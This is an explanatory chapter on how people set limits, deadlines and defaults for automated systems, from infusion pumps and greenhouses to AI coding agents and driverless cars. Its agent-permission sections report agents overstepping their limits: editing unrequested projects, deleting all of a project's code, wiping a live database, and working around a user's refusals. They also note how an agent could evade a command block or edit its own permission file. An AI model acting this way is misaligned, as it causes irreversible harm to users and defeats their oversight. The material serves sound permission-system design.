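An operator who has thirty seconds to prepare, rather than an hour, can't spell all this out. A *delegation interface* lets the operator choose how much to specify and leaves the rest to the machine. Miller and Raja Parasuraman set out the general case for such interfaces in 2007, using the metaphor of a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a rehearsed move with one word because the players already know its parts. Their Playbook software likewise needs the operator and the machine to share a model of the tasks.

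Miller describes a prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft. The mission leader works through it as follows:

1. She picks one of three plays, for example "airfield denial". The software knows that this play consists of an approach, an attack and a return, possibly with a strike on air defences.
2. She marks four points on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous.
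3. She picks the aircraft or leaves the choice to the planning program.
4. She presses "Finish Plan", or first opens one part of the play to add detail. For the approach, she can choose between flying in formation and flying dispersed, or limit the altitude at take-off.
5. The planning program fills in whatever she left open and checks the result. If the target lies beyond the range of the aircraft's fuel, it reports that no plan meets her conditions.

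An operator may need only five selections for a mission with several aircraft. The prototype accepted plans and stipulations, but it could not yet accept prohibitions such as "do not fly through this valley".

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple form of Playbook in a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants led up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. In one experiment, the interface raised the success rate and shortened the game when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In another, participants did best when they could both call plays and steer robots by hand, though their workload was slightly higher. The last experiment compared eight interfaces, and the flexible ones gave better results with four robots but not with eight.

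So the benefit disappeared when the operator had the most machines to manage, which is when a designer would most want it. The experiments do support keeping manual control alongside the plays, since a play fits only the situations someone prepared for. They are weaker evidence for real missions, because the task was a game and one of the researchers, Miller, designed the interface.

### Hard and soft limits on an infusion pump

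A smart infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Before the hospital puts it into use, pharmacists and clinicians load it with a *drug library*, a list of dose limits for each drug and type of ward. The nurse selects the ward and the drug and enters a dose, and the pump compares the dose with the limits. A *soft limit* triggers a warning that the nurse can override with a deliberate extra step. A *hard limit* blocks the dose, and the nurse must enter a different one to continue.

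Suppose the library for a sedative in intensive care has a soft limit of 40 units, which a nurse can override, and a hard limit of 100, which she cannot. If she wants 7.5 units but leaves out the decimal point and types 75, the pump warns her and she corrects the dose. If she wants 15 and types 150, the pump will not start. But if she wants 3.0 and types 30, the pump starts without a warning, because 30 is an ordinary dose for some other patients. With these limits, the pump blocks a tenfold error only when the intended dose is above 10 units, gives a warning when it is between 4 and 10, and accepts the error without warning when it is below 4.

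A soft limit of 25 would catch the last mistake too, but it would also produce warnings about many correct doses. A soft limit lets the pharmacists use their knowledge of the drug to warn about unusual doses, while the nurse, who knows the patient, can still give 60 units to someone who has grown tolerant and needs them. A hard limit belongs only at a dose that no patient on that ward could need. If the pharmacists set it too low, a nurse in an emergency may run the pump in a basic mode, available on many models, without any of the library's limits.

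### Deny, allow, ask

AI agents that write software now work under similar lists. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as an approval gate. The gate first checks each proposed action against the deny rules and unconditionally blocks any action that matches one. It then checks the remaining actions against the allow rules, lets through those that match, and refers the rest to a person. Because the deny rules come first, an agent that may read every file in a project but may not read password files can't read a password file inside the project.

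Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Editing a file that has a saved earlier version is easy to undo and can do little damage, so an allow rule can cover it. Wiping the only copy of a customer database is irreversible and very damaging, so it belongs under a deny rule. The human gate suits mixed cases, such as an email to a customer, which nobody can recall but which seldom does much harm. The gate blocks safe actions if the categories are coarse, and somebody has to maintain a long list if they are very fine.

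Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems on the market in April 2026. Sixteen let users set the agent's boundaries, such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval while the agent ran, and 14 accepted written rules. None relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe, although some products now let a model make some permission decisions.

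A written rule that nothing enforces depends on the agent following it, so designers shouldn't count it as a limit. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the model had not followed the user's instructions. Sometimes it ignored them, and sometimes they had dropped out of its working memory when the software shortened a long session.

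Even enforced rules can fail if they name a command instead of its effect. If an operator blocks the standard delete command, an agent can still delete the same file with a line of Python. Huang and Zhou propose barriers that apply whatever command the agent uses: isolated files, a restricted network, and a spending cap. They accept that tighter barriers also limit what the agent can do.

Another remedy is to make an agent's actions easier to undo. In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered from the harm, the loss was permanent. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and lets the user add access rules as the work goes on. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed it, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the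 agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. Because the layer makes most file changes reversible, an allow rule can cover many more of them. The layer does not help once a password has leaked.

### What software developers permit

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About half said they constrain an agent before it starts. The table lists some kinds of request they were more willing, less willing or never willing to grant.

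| Request | Answer | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read without changing anything | More likely to grant | 98% |
| Act in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82% |
| Act within clearly bounded access | More likely to grant | 81% |
| Delete files | Less likely to grant | 69% |
| Do something that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67% |
| Read sensitive data | Never grant | 62% |
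| Use full administrator rights | Never grant | 56% |
| Delete files | Never grant | 23% |

These are volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and people under time pressure may behave differently. Most of the answers are easy to turn into rules. Once an operator has said which data are sensitive, she can write "never read sensitive data" as a deny rule in a minute. "Doesn't fit the task" is much harder to write as a rule, because the same edit may be right in one task and uncalled for in the next.

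Several of the interviewees had run into this gap. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another gave an agent full permission and found that it had added extra files and rewritten the project's introduction. Neither agent broke a rule. Zhong and colleagues found worse cases. In one, a user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. The simplest defence is to set permissions for each task, so that an agent working on one project cannot change others. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because an agent can still do too much within one project.

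A refusal can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether the new method complied with his refusals. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to distinguish "you may not read my password file" from "do nothing that needs my password". The first leaves the agent free to look for another route, which is often what the user wants, while the second rules out the whole approach.

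There is also evidence against relying on rules that users write themselves. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan (2026) in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than requiring approval for each action did. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was running, and then approved most of the overreach when it asked. An advance limit helps only if it settles that decision beforehand, so a designer might offer sensible deny and allow rules as a starting point instead of a blank form with "ask" as the easy answer.

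### When two limits conflict

Two limits on the same list can conflict, so that no action satisfies both. Miller encountered this problem in software that allocated radio capacity on a battlefield. A commander might give all requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, but give 0.8 to a reconnaissance unit's request for weather data from one particular satellite. Both rules match the unit's request. The software applies the first matching rule in an ordered list, so the commander typically puts the most specific rule first. If the general rule came first, the specific one would never take effect.

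Specificity settles a conflict only when one rule is an exception to the other. Imagine a grower who sets these limits for the software that runs her greenhouse:

| Limit | Form | What it protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the air near 24 °C | Goal | Growth of the crop |
| Never open the roof vents in wind above 60 km/h | Forbidden action | People near the glass |
| Never let the air exceed 35 °C | Numerical bound | Survival of the crop |
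| Run the misting nozzles only from 5 to 9 a.m. | Permitted time | Water bill |
| Ask before using more than 2,000 litres in a day | Condition for asking | Water bill |

The grower assumed that strong wind comes with cool weather. One afternoon a hot wind blows at 70 km/h, and the air inside the greenhouse is at 33 °C and rising by half a degree a minute. It will pass the 35 °C limit in four minutes unless the vents open, but the wind limit requires them to stay closed. Neither limit has priority over the other. The software can ask the grower, but she is 15 minutes away.

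She has also written a rule that ranks limits that protect people first, limits that protect the crop second, and limits that save money third. The vents therefore stay closed, because opening them would break a limit that protects people. The same rule lets the software break the limit on misting hours to protect the crop, and fifteen minutes of misting uses well under 2,000 litres. If misting halves the rise, the air still exceeds the 35-degree limit, but it reaches 36.75 °C by the time she arrives instead of 40.5 °C.

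She could have found this conflict in advance by checking each pair of limits for a situation in which the system could not respect both. Five limits make ten pairs, but fifty make 1,225, which are better checked by software. Checking pairs can also miss conflicts among three limits at once. A priority rule is useful because it also covers the combinations nobody checked.

### Who may set a limit

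The grower can rank her limits alone because she owns the greenhouse. In larger organisations, several people have a say. Miller's radio software passes each request up the chain of command, and each superior decides whether their own value acts as a ceiling or a floor on the value from below, or is averaged with it. In his example, a unit's commander gives a request an importance of 0.9. The next superior gives it 0.5 and insists on that value. The commander at the top gives it 0.7 and asks for the average of 0.5 and 0.7, so the final importance is 0.6. The chain is shorter on the infusion pump, where the nurse can override the pharmacists' soft limits but not their hard ones.

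Deciding who should set a limit is harder when the limit protects people who have no say in it. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) proposed an "ethical knob" for driverless cars that would let passengers choose whom the car favours in a crash that must harm someone. The settings run from altruistic, which favours people outside the car, through impartial, to egoistic, which favours the passengers. The manufacturer would only have to implement the passengers' choice. The proposal was partly a response to a legal problem, since a driver who swerves to save her own life may be able to plead necessity, while a programmer who made the same choice in advance may not.

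In a simple version of the knob, the car gives each passenger's life a weight of *w* and each outsider's life a weight of 1 − *w*. With one passenger and two people on the road, it protects the passenger if *w* > 2(1 − *w*), that is, if *w* is above two thirds. Turning the knob from 0.6 to 0.7 would therefore make the car save the passenger instead of the two people on the road.

Gogoll and Müller (2017) argued that the state should impose one setting, which minimises harm to everyone in traffic. They reasoned that personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a worse result for all. Suppose a million people ride in cars and walk beside them equally often, and each year there are 100 crashes in which either one passenger or two people outside must die. If all cars are impartial, each person's yearly risk is 100 in a million. Someone who switches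 to egoistic alone cuts their own risk to almost nothing. But if everyone switches, the risk rises to 200 in a million. Anyone who then switches back alone faces a risk of 300 in a million, so nobody has a reason to do it, although everyone would be safer if they all switched back.

Surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) fit the first half of this argument. People approved of cars that sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that protect them. They also disliked a law requiring such sacrifices and said they would be less likely to buy a car subject to it. If driverless cars prevent many ordinary crashes, a law that puts off buyers could lead to more deaths than it prevents in the rare crashes that force this choice. Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020) defended adjustable settings on other grounds, arguing that they give a person control over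 the outcome and so make it clearer who is responsible.

The prisoner's dilemma also depends on everyone sharing the risks equally. Someone who rides as much as the others but walks only a quarter as often faces a risk of 50 in a million when all cars are egoistic and 100 in a million when all are impartial. That person gains from the knob at the expense of people who mostly walk. The better argument for a common setting is therefore fairness to people outside the car, who never agreed to the passenger's choice. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving similarly held in 2017 that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them. Passengers can still choose the speed, the route and how sharply the car brakes, within limits set by someone accountable to everyone on the road.

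### Changing limits and keeping them current

Designers often let anyone tighten a limit but let only a senior person loosen it. This works where stopping is safe, but it can fail in the greenhouse, where a worker who lowers the wind limit from 60 to 10 km/h keeps the vents shut on most warm days. Permission to change a limit should depend on what could go wrong if the limit is tightened as well as if it is loosened. The system itself should not have this permission, because an agent that can edit the file containing its own permissions can remove its limits.

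A useful notice of a change gives the old and new values, who made the change, and when it expires. It should also explain how the system will now behave differently, which may not be clear from the values alone. Miller's priority rules allow this because software can apply them to hypothetical situations as well as real ones. The greenhouse software could replay last summer's weather under the new wind limit and report that the vents would have stayed shut on 40 more days. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues wanted a permanent place to see which permissions are active, a simpler feature that agents often lack.

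Limits become outdated when the situation changes and nobody revises them. With agents, they mostly become too loose. A user clicks "always allow" to get through one task, perhaps only because she is tired of the requests, and the permission stays in place afterward. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found no system on the market with a principled way to narrow such permissions again. They attribute a Replit agent's deletion of a company's live database in July 2025 to boundaries that let the agent write to live systems during development work. Limits can also stay too tight, as Waymo's confirmation check at dark traffic lights did while its fleet grew.

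Expiry dates deal with the first kind of staleness. If a permission ends with the task, the user has to click once more next time, but a forgotten permission does no further damage. An expiry date would be dangerous for a protective limit, such as the hard limit on a sedative, because the limit could lapse before a pharmacist reviewed it. Such a limit needs a review date, and it stays in force until someone has done the review. The hospital also has to check that the new version has reached every pump, because a pump that has been in storage may still be running the old library.

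## Detecting that a decision will come too late

Limits set in advance don't cover every case, and the system has to decide the rest under time pressure. If it won't finish in time, it has to detect that early enough for someone else to decide.

An airport baggage system might photograph a suitcase with a torn label and compare the picture with photographs from check-in to work out which flight the case belongs to. Sixty seconds after the photograph, the case reaches a junction where a diverter can send it towards the right aircraft. Without an answer by then, the case goes to a storeroom and misses its flight. A clerk can often identify the case from the same pictures, but if the software searches until the last second and finds no match, she has no time to look.

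### Algorithms that can stop early

A system that runs out of time may still have a usable answer, depending on the kind of algorithm it runs. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, coined the name *anytime algorithm* for a procedure that can pause and resume with almost no overhead, returns an answer whenever it is stopped, and gives better answers the longer it runs. They contrasted such algorithms with one-shot procedures, which produce nothing until a fixed time has passed. In their example, a robot has to classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. If a one-shot procedure needs more time than is available, the robot has to carry out a default reaction. They thought one-shot procedures would do well where the available time hardly varies, but considered such problems rather rare.

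A *performance profile* describes how the quality of an answer grows with running time, and it helps a system divide its time between cases. Suppose the robot has a 50% chance of misclassifying an object after one second of analysis, and this chance halves with each further second. One object reaches the end of the belt in 4 seconds and another in 10. If the robot splits the first 4 seconds equally and then works on the remaining object, it has a 75% chance of classifying the first correctly and a 99.6% chance for the second. Dean and Boddy's method plans backwards from the last deadline. The final 6 seconds can only go to the second object and are enough for a 98.4% chance, so the method gives all of the first 4 seconds to the first object, which raises its chance to 93.8%.

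*Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) distinguishes *interruptible* algorithms, which can be stopped without warning, from *contract* algorithms, which must be given their running time at the start. A contract algorithm given 20 seconds can schedule its work to fill them, but if someone stops it after 19, it may have no usable result.

A designer who has only a contract algorithm and doesn't know the deadline can run it repeatedly, for 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keep the last finished answer. If the interruption comes just before 15 seconds have passed, the 8-second run is lost and the 4-second answer remains. In the worst case, the system has an answer that a single run could have produced in about a quarter of the time. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, by Zilberstein and co-authors, shows how to choose the best sequence of runs, with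 or without statistical information about the deadline.

A performance profile usually gives an average, but an individual case may progress much more slowly. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996) therefore proposes checking the algorithm while it runs. The method accounts for how much the algorithm's performance varies, how well the monitor can assess the current answer, and how much time the checks may take from the algorithm.

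### When more computation is worth the time

Russell and Wefald (1991) gave a general rule that a system should keep computing as long as the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the loss from the delay. A computation that can't change what the system does therefore has no value, no matter how much information it adds.

Suppose that on the jar line, packing a cracked jar causes a loss of 10 and discarding a sound one causes a loss of 1. If the software estimates a 20% chance of a crack, the expected loss is 2 for keeping the jar and 0.8 for rejecting it, so the software should reject it. An analysis that settled the question would remove the expected loss of 0.8, so it is worth running if the delay causes a smaller loss than that. A quick second look that could move the estimate only to 15% or 25% has no value, because rejecting the jar is better whenever the chance of a crack is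 above about 9%.

Under a hard deadline, an answer may keep its full value until the deadline passes and then lose all of it. Suppose the system has an answer worth 6 more than the default action and could produce one worth 10 more by computing further. If it must give up the first answer to continue, it should continue when the chance of being late is 30%, which gives an expected value of 7, but not when it is 50%, which gives 5. If the system can store the first answer, which takes few resources, it can continue in both cases and use that answer whenever the second is late.

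The time available for computing can also shrink as the answer changes. Dean and Boddy calculated the deadline for computing by subtracting the time needed to carry out the robot's current best answer from the time of the event. If the answer for an object changes from "push the button", which takes no time, to "pick it up", which takes 4 seconds, the robot has to stop computing 4 seconds earlier.

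### Timers and simple backup controllers

A *watchdog timer* is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that counts down to zero unless the main program keeps resetting it. If the program hangs and the counter reaches zero, the hardware restarts the program or puts the machine into a safe state. The watchdog detects a program that has stopped but not one that is slow. The suitcase software could reset it ten times a second while making no progress on a particular case, so each decision also needs its own timer.

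A timer for detecting late decisions has to start when the event happens, rather than when the software begins to handle it. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) tested language models on simulated laboratory decisions with deadlines. In one experiment, they started the clock when a measurement became available. Preparing the requests and spacing them out took a median of 4.6 seconds. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, this alone made at least 96.5% of the answers late. A timer that started when the request went out would not have counted any of this delay.

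A system needs a fallback for when a timer runs out. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a much simpler, thoroughly verified one stands ready to replace it. A monitor triggers the switch. Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor will switch soon enough and that the simple controller can keep the machine under control from there, not that the complex controller is always right or on time.

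For example, a driverless forklift moving at 2 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance every tenth of a second, the forklift may travel another 0.2 metres between checks. To avoid a collision, the monitor must therefore switch to the braking controller at 2.2 metres from an obstacle, even if the complex controller would have found a way round it a moment later. Switching earlier would cause more unnecessary stops. The monitor and braking controller also need their own processor and power supply, because a failure that stops the complex controller could otherwise stop them too.

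### The last useful moment to ask a person

A person needs much more notice than a braking controller. The latest moment at which the system can ask is

latest time to ask = D − H(p) − A.

D is the time by which the decision must have taken effect, A is the time needed to carry out the answer, and H(p) is the time within which a share p of people respond, including any wait in a queue. In the suitcase example, D is 60 seconds. If 95% of the clerk's answers arrive within 35 seconds and the diverter needs 5 seconds to move, the software must ask by second 20. (On the jar line, the 11.5-second deadline already allowed for the half second that the arm needs, so a designer would not subtract it again.)

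As with drivers, the result depends heavily on p. If the airport wants 99% of answers in time and the slowest 1% of the clerk's answers take longer than 55 seconds, the software has to send the clerk the question at second 0, before it has tried anything.

At second 20, the software often has no sign that it will fail, because an unsuccessful search can look just like one that is about to succeed. Designers can, however, use ordinary logs of past cases to work out its chance of succeeding in time. Suppose that out of 1,000 suitcases, the software identifies 900 within 10 seconds, another 40 by second 20, and another 18 by second 55, when the diverter must have its answer. Of the 60 suitcases still unidentified at second 20, it identifies only 18, or 30%, by the deadline, even though it succeeds with 95.8% of all suitcases. The 30% rate is the relevant one at second 20 because it covers only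 the suitcases that have already taken that long.

When a language model produces its answer word by word, the system can also estimate whether the answer will be finished in time. If the model generates *r* tokens (pieces of words) a second and its first token appears at time *t*, it can produce about *r* × (*D* − *t*) tokens by the deadline *D*. If a typical answer is longer than that, the system can ask a person immediately. The estimate is rough, though. Barazandeh and colleagues applied it to a heavily loaded server and predicted that 11% of answers would be on time, but only 1.4% were.

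Some systems can also report how confident they are as soon as they have an answer. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program trained to imitate a scripted player in the video game Doom. On game situations held back from training, the program chose the script's action 96.1% of the time. It was at least 90% confident in 90.8% of the situations, and it matched the script in 98.4% of those. Handing over the other 9.2% would catch about six in ten of its disagreements with the script, but roughly three in four of those handovers would be unnecessary because the program had chosen the script's action anyway. The test used recorded situations, so it doesn't show how well a person or a larger model would handle the handovers during play.

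### Asking early or computing further

Asking early gives the person more time but interrupts them for cases the software would have solved. A designer can compare asking early with asking later by adding up the expected losses of each. Suppose a missed flight counts as a loss of 100 and interrupting the clerk as a loss of 10. The clerk answers within 30 seconds in 85% of cases, 35 seconds in 95%, 45 seconds in 98% and 55 seconds in 99%. The software keeps searching while she looks, and by second 25 it identifies 6 of the 60 suitcases that were unidentified at second 20. The table gives the results for 1,000 suitcases.

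| When the software asks | Requests | Missed flights | Cost of interruptions | Cost of missed flights | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second 0 | 1,000 | 0.42 | 10,000 | 42 | 10,042 |
| Second 10 | 100 | 0.84 | 1,000 | 84 | 1,084 |
| Second 20 | 60 | 2.1 | 600 | 210 | 810 |
| Second 25 | 54 | 6.3 | 540 | 630 | 1,170 |
| Never | 0 | 42 | 0 | 4,200 | 4,200 |

Of these options, asking at second 20 results in the lowest loss. Waiting from second 10 to second 20 spares the clerk 40 requests and causes about one more missed flight, whereas waiting another five seconds spares her only 6 requests and causes four more missed flights. The designer no longer has to pick a percentile in advance, because the losses determine how much lateness to accept.

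The best moment depends on the cost of an interruption. If it costs 2 instead of 10, the software should ask at second 10. For a suitcase unidentified at second 20, a request is worth making if

(chance that the software fails) × (chance that the person answers in time) × (loss avoided) > cost of the interruption.

Here the left side is 0.7 × 0.95 × 100, or 66.5, so the software should ask unless taking up the clerk's attention would do a lot of harm. It might, if she has several urgent cases and each new request makes another one late.

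The table also assumes that the clerk's slow answers are spread evenly across all the suitcases. But a suitcase that the software fails to identify may also take her longer, because the picture is blurred or there are dozens of similar black suitcases. She would then miss the deadline for more of the suitcases where her answer mattered. When the most valuable answers also take the longest, a deadline can do much more harm than it appears to.

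### Why late answers can be the valuable ones

Barazandeh and colleagues measured this link for language models. In their simulated laboratory, a model receives a few noisy measurements of an optical fibre or a batch of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor particles) and must accept or reject the sample. Accepting a good sample scores 1, accepting a bad one scores −1, and rejecting a sample scores 0, minus a tiny penalty for removing it. If the model answers late, the system rejects the sample. Because the researchers specified all the probabilities, they could calculate the best decision exactly.

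The main comparison was between two settings of Claude Haiku 5.5: a fast mode, which answers directly, and a thinking mode, which can reason first. If time is ignored, thinking reduced the average loss relative to the best possible decision from 0.268 to 0.057. Most of the fast mode's loss came from asking for more work on samples that it should have accepted. The instructions stated how long each action took and when work had to stop, but the model had to infer that no further action would fit. A good part of the benefit of thinking therefore came from recognising that too little time was left for another action.

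In a separate experiment where the only options were to accept or reject, thinking was worth 0.123 more per decision than the fast mode when the deadline was 60 seconds, but only 0.005 more when it was 2.1 seconds. About half the thinking answers missed the shorter deadline.

An evaluator who had only the usual summary figures would probably multiply the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer. Suppose that answers are worth 0.2 more than the default action on average and half of them are on time. The product is 0.1. But if the on-time answers are worth 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, the system delivers only half of 0.05, or 0.025, a quarter of the prediction. The researchers express the error as

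predicted value − delivered value = −π Cov(T, v) = π × t × (1 − t) × (v_late − v_on).

Here π is the share of answers that are valid, T is 1 for a valid answer that arrives on time and 0 for one that is late, and v is an answer's value over the default. Cov(T, v), the covariance of T and v, is negative when late answers are worth more. On the right, t is the share of valid answers that are on time, and v_late and v_on are the average values of late and on-time answers. In the example, all answers are valid, so the error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075. The error is zero when all or none of the valid answers are on time, and largest when half are on time, for a given difference in value.

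To measure the error, the researchers collected answers to 1,200 new decisions with instructions that allowed 60 seconds, then replayed the recorded arrival times against shorter deadlines. At a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 45% of the thinking answers were on time. These were worth 0.051 on average, while the late ones would have been worth 0.251 had they arrived in time. Multiplying the on-time share by the average value of all thinking answers gives a predicted value of 0.073 per decision, but thinking delivered only 0.023. Even after the researchers grouped similar decisions together, the prediction was 0.047, about twice the delivered value.

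When the model was free to reason, 96% of the answers that arrived on time had used no thinking tokens, while the late answers had used a median of 225. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens were worth about ten times as much as those with no thinking tokens, but none arrived within 2.1 seconds. The deadline therefore discarded the answers for which reasoning had helped most.

A repeat with 300 new decisions produced a similar error, but this time the thinking mode came out slightly ahead, by a margin that chance could explain. The fast mode had been ahead in the main replay. Using the wrong method does not always lead to a wrong choice. When the researchers used both methods to select among several models and settings, the value of the selections differed in only 4 of 42 comparisons, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

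The tasks were synthetic and could have been solved by an exact calculation, so the results don't predict how much a real laboratory would lose. Each task was a single decision, and all the models in the replays came from one provider. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already decided well in fast mode, the researchers didn't detect a benefit from thinking or an effect of the deadline. They also couldn't separate the effect of thinking from that of the decision's difficulty. This may not matter much to a designer, since a deadline discards late answers whatever the cause.

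### How load makes answers late

In another experiment, Barazandeh and colleagues ran a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor and sent it requests in simultaneous bursts. With 8 requests at once, 79.2% of the thinking-mode answers met a 45-second deadline, but with 56, only 1.4% did. The server's total output rose from 140 to 438 tokens a second, so an engineer who watched only that figure would have seen an improvement.

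Because the requests shared the processor, the average speed of an answer fell from about 36 to 17 tokens a second, and the first token appeared later. That left time for roughly 600 tokens before the deadline instead of 1,500, but the median thinking answer at high load was about 1,260 tokens long. Answers in the fast mode had only seven tokens and all arrived on time. A system can therefore switch to short answers when many requests arrive together, before the long ones start to miss their deadlines.

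The system can also request a fast answer and a thinking answer at once, and use the fast one if the thinking answer is late. Together, the two one-shot procedures work somewhat like an anytime algorithm, giving an early answer that a better one may replace. When the researchers replayed this rule on recorded answers at five deadlines, it gained 0.0077 per decision over the better single mode at each deadline. A live test at the two shortest deadlines was inconclusive. The rule cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone, which is a lot for such a small gain, but it may be worth the money where a missed deadline wastes an expensive sample.

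### A cliff at 400 milliseconds

Shin and colleagues examined what happens around the deadline in a simulated inspection line, where each part passes a camera and reaches a diverter 400 milliseconds later. A decision program can pass the part, reject it, send it for rework or refer it to someone else. If no decision has arrived when the part reaches the diverter, the part passes by default. The researchers set a penalty of 100 for a missed defect and 20 for a wrongly rejected part, with smaller penalties for the other outcomes. They compared a small learned program with an exact rule that was always given the part's true state, and added a fixed delay to the answers of both.

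The exact rule cost 0.03 per part with any added delay up to 380 milliseconds. At 400 milliseconds, every decision was late and the cost rose to 7.52. The learned program cost 0.88 per part without added delay, because it let 11.2% of the defective parts through, but it also cost 7.52 at 400 milliseconds. Improving its decisions would therefore not have lowered the cost once they were late. Even an untrained program cost less when it decided on time (5.00 per part) than the exact rule did when it was late.

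With such a sharp threshold, the average delay is a poor guide to the risk. When the researchers randomly varied the exact rule's delay by up to 50 milliseconds either side of a 360-millisecond average, the rule was late for 30.4% of the parts, and its cost rose from 0.03 to 2.06.

The researchers had predicted a sharp change between 370 and 380 milliseconds of added delay, but the learned program was already late for 7.3% of the parts at 340. They were running four simulations at once on the same computer. Half of the program's answers came back within 3.7 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% took 66.7 milliseconds or longer. When the researchers ran one simulation at a time, the slowest 1% took a little over 4 milliseconds, and the program was late for less than half a percent of the parts at delays from 340 to 370 milliseconds. An engineer who tested the program with one simulation running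 would have concluded that it could tolerate an added delay of 370 milliseconds, but with four running, 6% of the parts went through without a decision at that delay.

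## Choosing what happens when nobody decides

A system with a deadline has a default action even if nobody chose one. If the jar line's programmers never considered jars left undecided at the deadline, the arm stays still and the factory routinely ships glass that may be cracked, although nobody there agreed to that.

Engineers in process plants choose in advance which way a valve should move if its power or air pressure fails. Many valves contain a spring that then moves them to that position. The spring closes a valve on a fuel line and opens one on a cooling-water line, so the right default for the same fault depends on what the valve controls. The spring also works without the computer, which may be the part that failed.

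### Six kinds of default

| Default action | Where it is safe | Where it does harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | A conveyor belt | A car on a railway crossing |
| Hold the last command | A heating valve, for a few seconds | Steering, when the road begins to bend |
| Continue in a reduced mode | A car with one failed camera that can drive slowly on the others | A car that can't tell which sensors have failed |
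| Refuse | A payment that can wait until tomorrow | Restarting a server that the system has already shut down |
| Proceed | Making a backup copy of a file | Deleting the original |
| Pass to another system | A braking controller with its own sensors and power | A backup that relies on the sensor that failed |

How long a default stays safe matters as much as where it is safe. Suppose a car at 100 km/h loses its steering computer just as a straight road begins to curve with a radius of 500 metres. If the wheels stay straight, the car is about d²/(2 × 500) metres off its line after d metres, or 0.8 metres after one second and 3.1 metres, most of a lane, after two. Holding the last steering command is therefore safe for only a few tenths of a second, and the designer needs another default to follow it.

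A reduced mode can also be safe only for a while. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) mentions a car that has lost the backup for its internal power supply. It still drives normally, but one more failure would leave it without power. It may be sensible to drive slowly to the next exit, but probably not to finish a two-hour journey.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A *fail-safe* system responds to a failure by moving to a harmless state. A *fail-operational* system keeps doing its job despite the failure, and a *fail-degraded* one does so with lower performance. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that writers in the automotive field use these terms inconsistently. Some expect a fail-operational car to finish its journey, and others only expect it to keep working until it has stopped safely.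 A specification should therefore state which functions must survive a failure and for how long.

The harmless state has to be a state of the car, the plant or the patient rather than of the computer, a point made about real-time systems by Kopetz, a computer scientist whose definition Stolte and colleagues discuss. Engineers call a steering computer *fail-silent* if it switches off when it detects a fault in itself. Switching off is enough when a second computer takes over, but a car with only one can no longer steer. The International Atomic Energy Agency adds that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation. The spring on the fuel valve protects against a power cut but not against dirt that jams the valve open.

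If the machine can reach a harmless state before the failure does damage, fail-safe design is enough. An aircraft over the ocean can't, so some of its equipment has to keep working until it lands. The length of that period largely determines how reliable the backup must be. Suppose a backup computer fails once in 10,000 hours on average, independently of the main one. The chance that it fails during the 10 seconds a car takes to brake to a stop is about 3 in 10 million. Over the remaining three hours of a flight, it is 3 in 10,000, about a thousand times higher.

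For driverless vehicles, the harmless state is called the *minimal risk condition*. This is the stable state, usually a stop, that the vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue, and the movement towards it is the *minimal risk manoeuvre*. The name is misleading, since the risk need not be small. Kröger and Brettin describe the condition as merely the state with the least risk available in the current situation. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) counts an action as a minimal risk manoeuvre only if the vehicle analyses its surroundings. A car that always brakes in its lane may reach a minimal risk condition only by chance.

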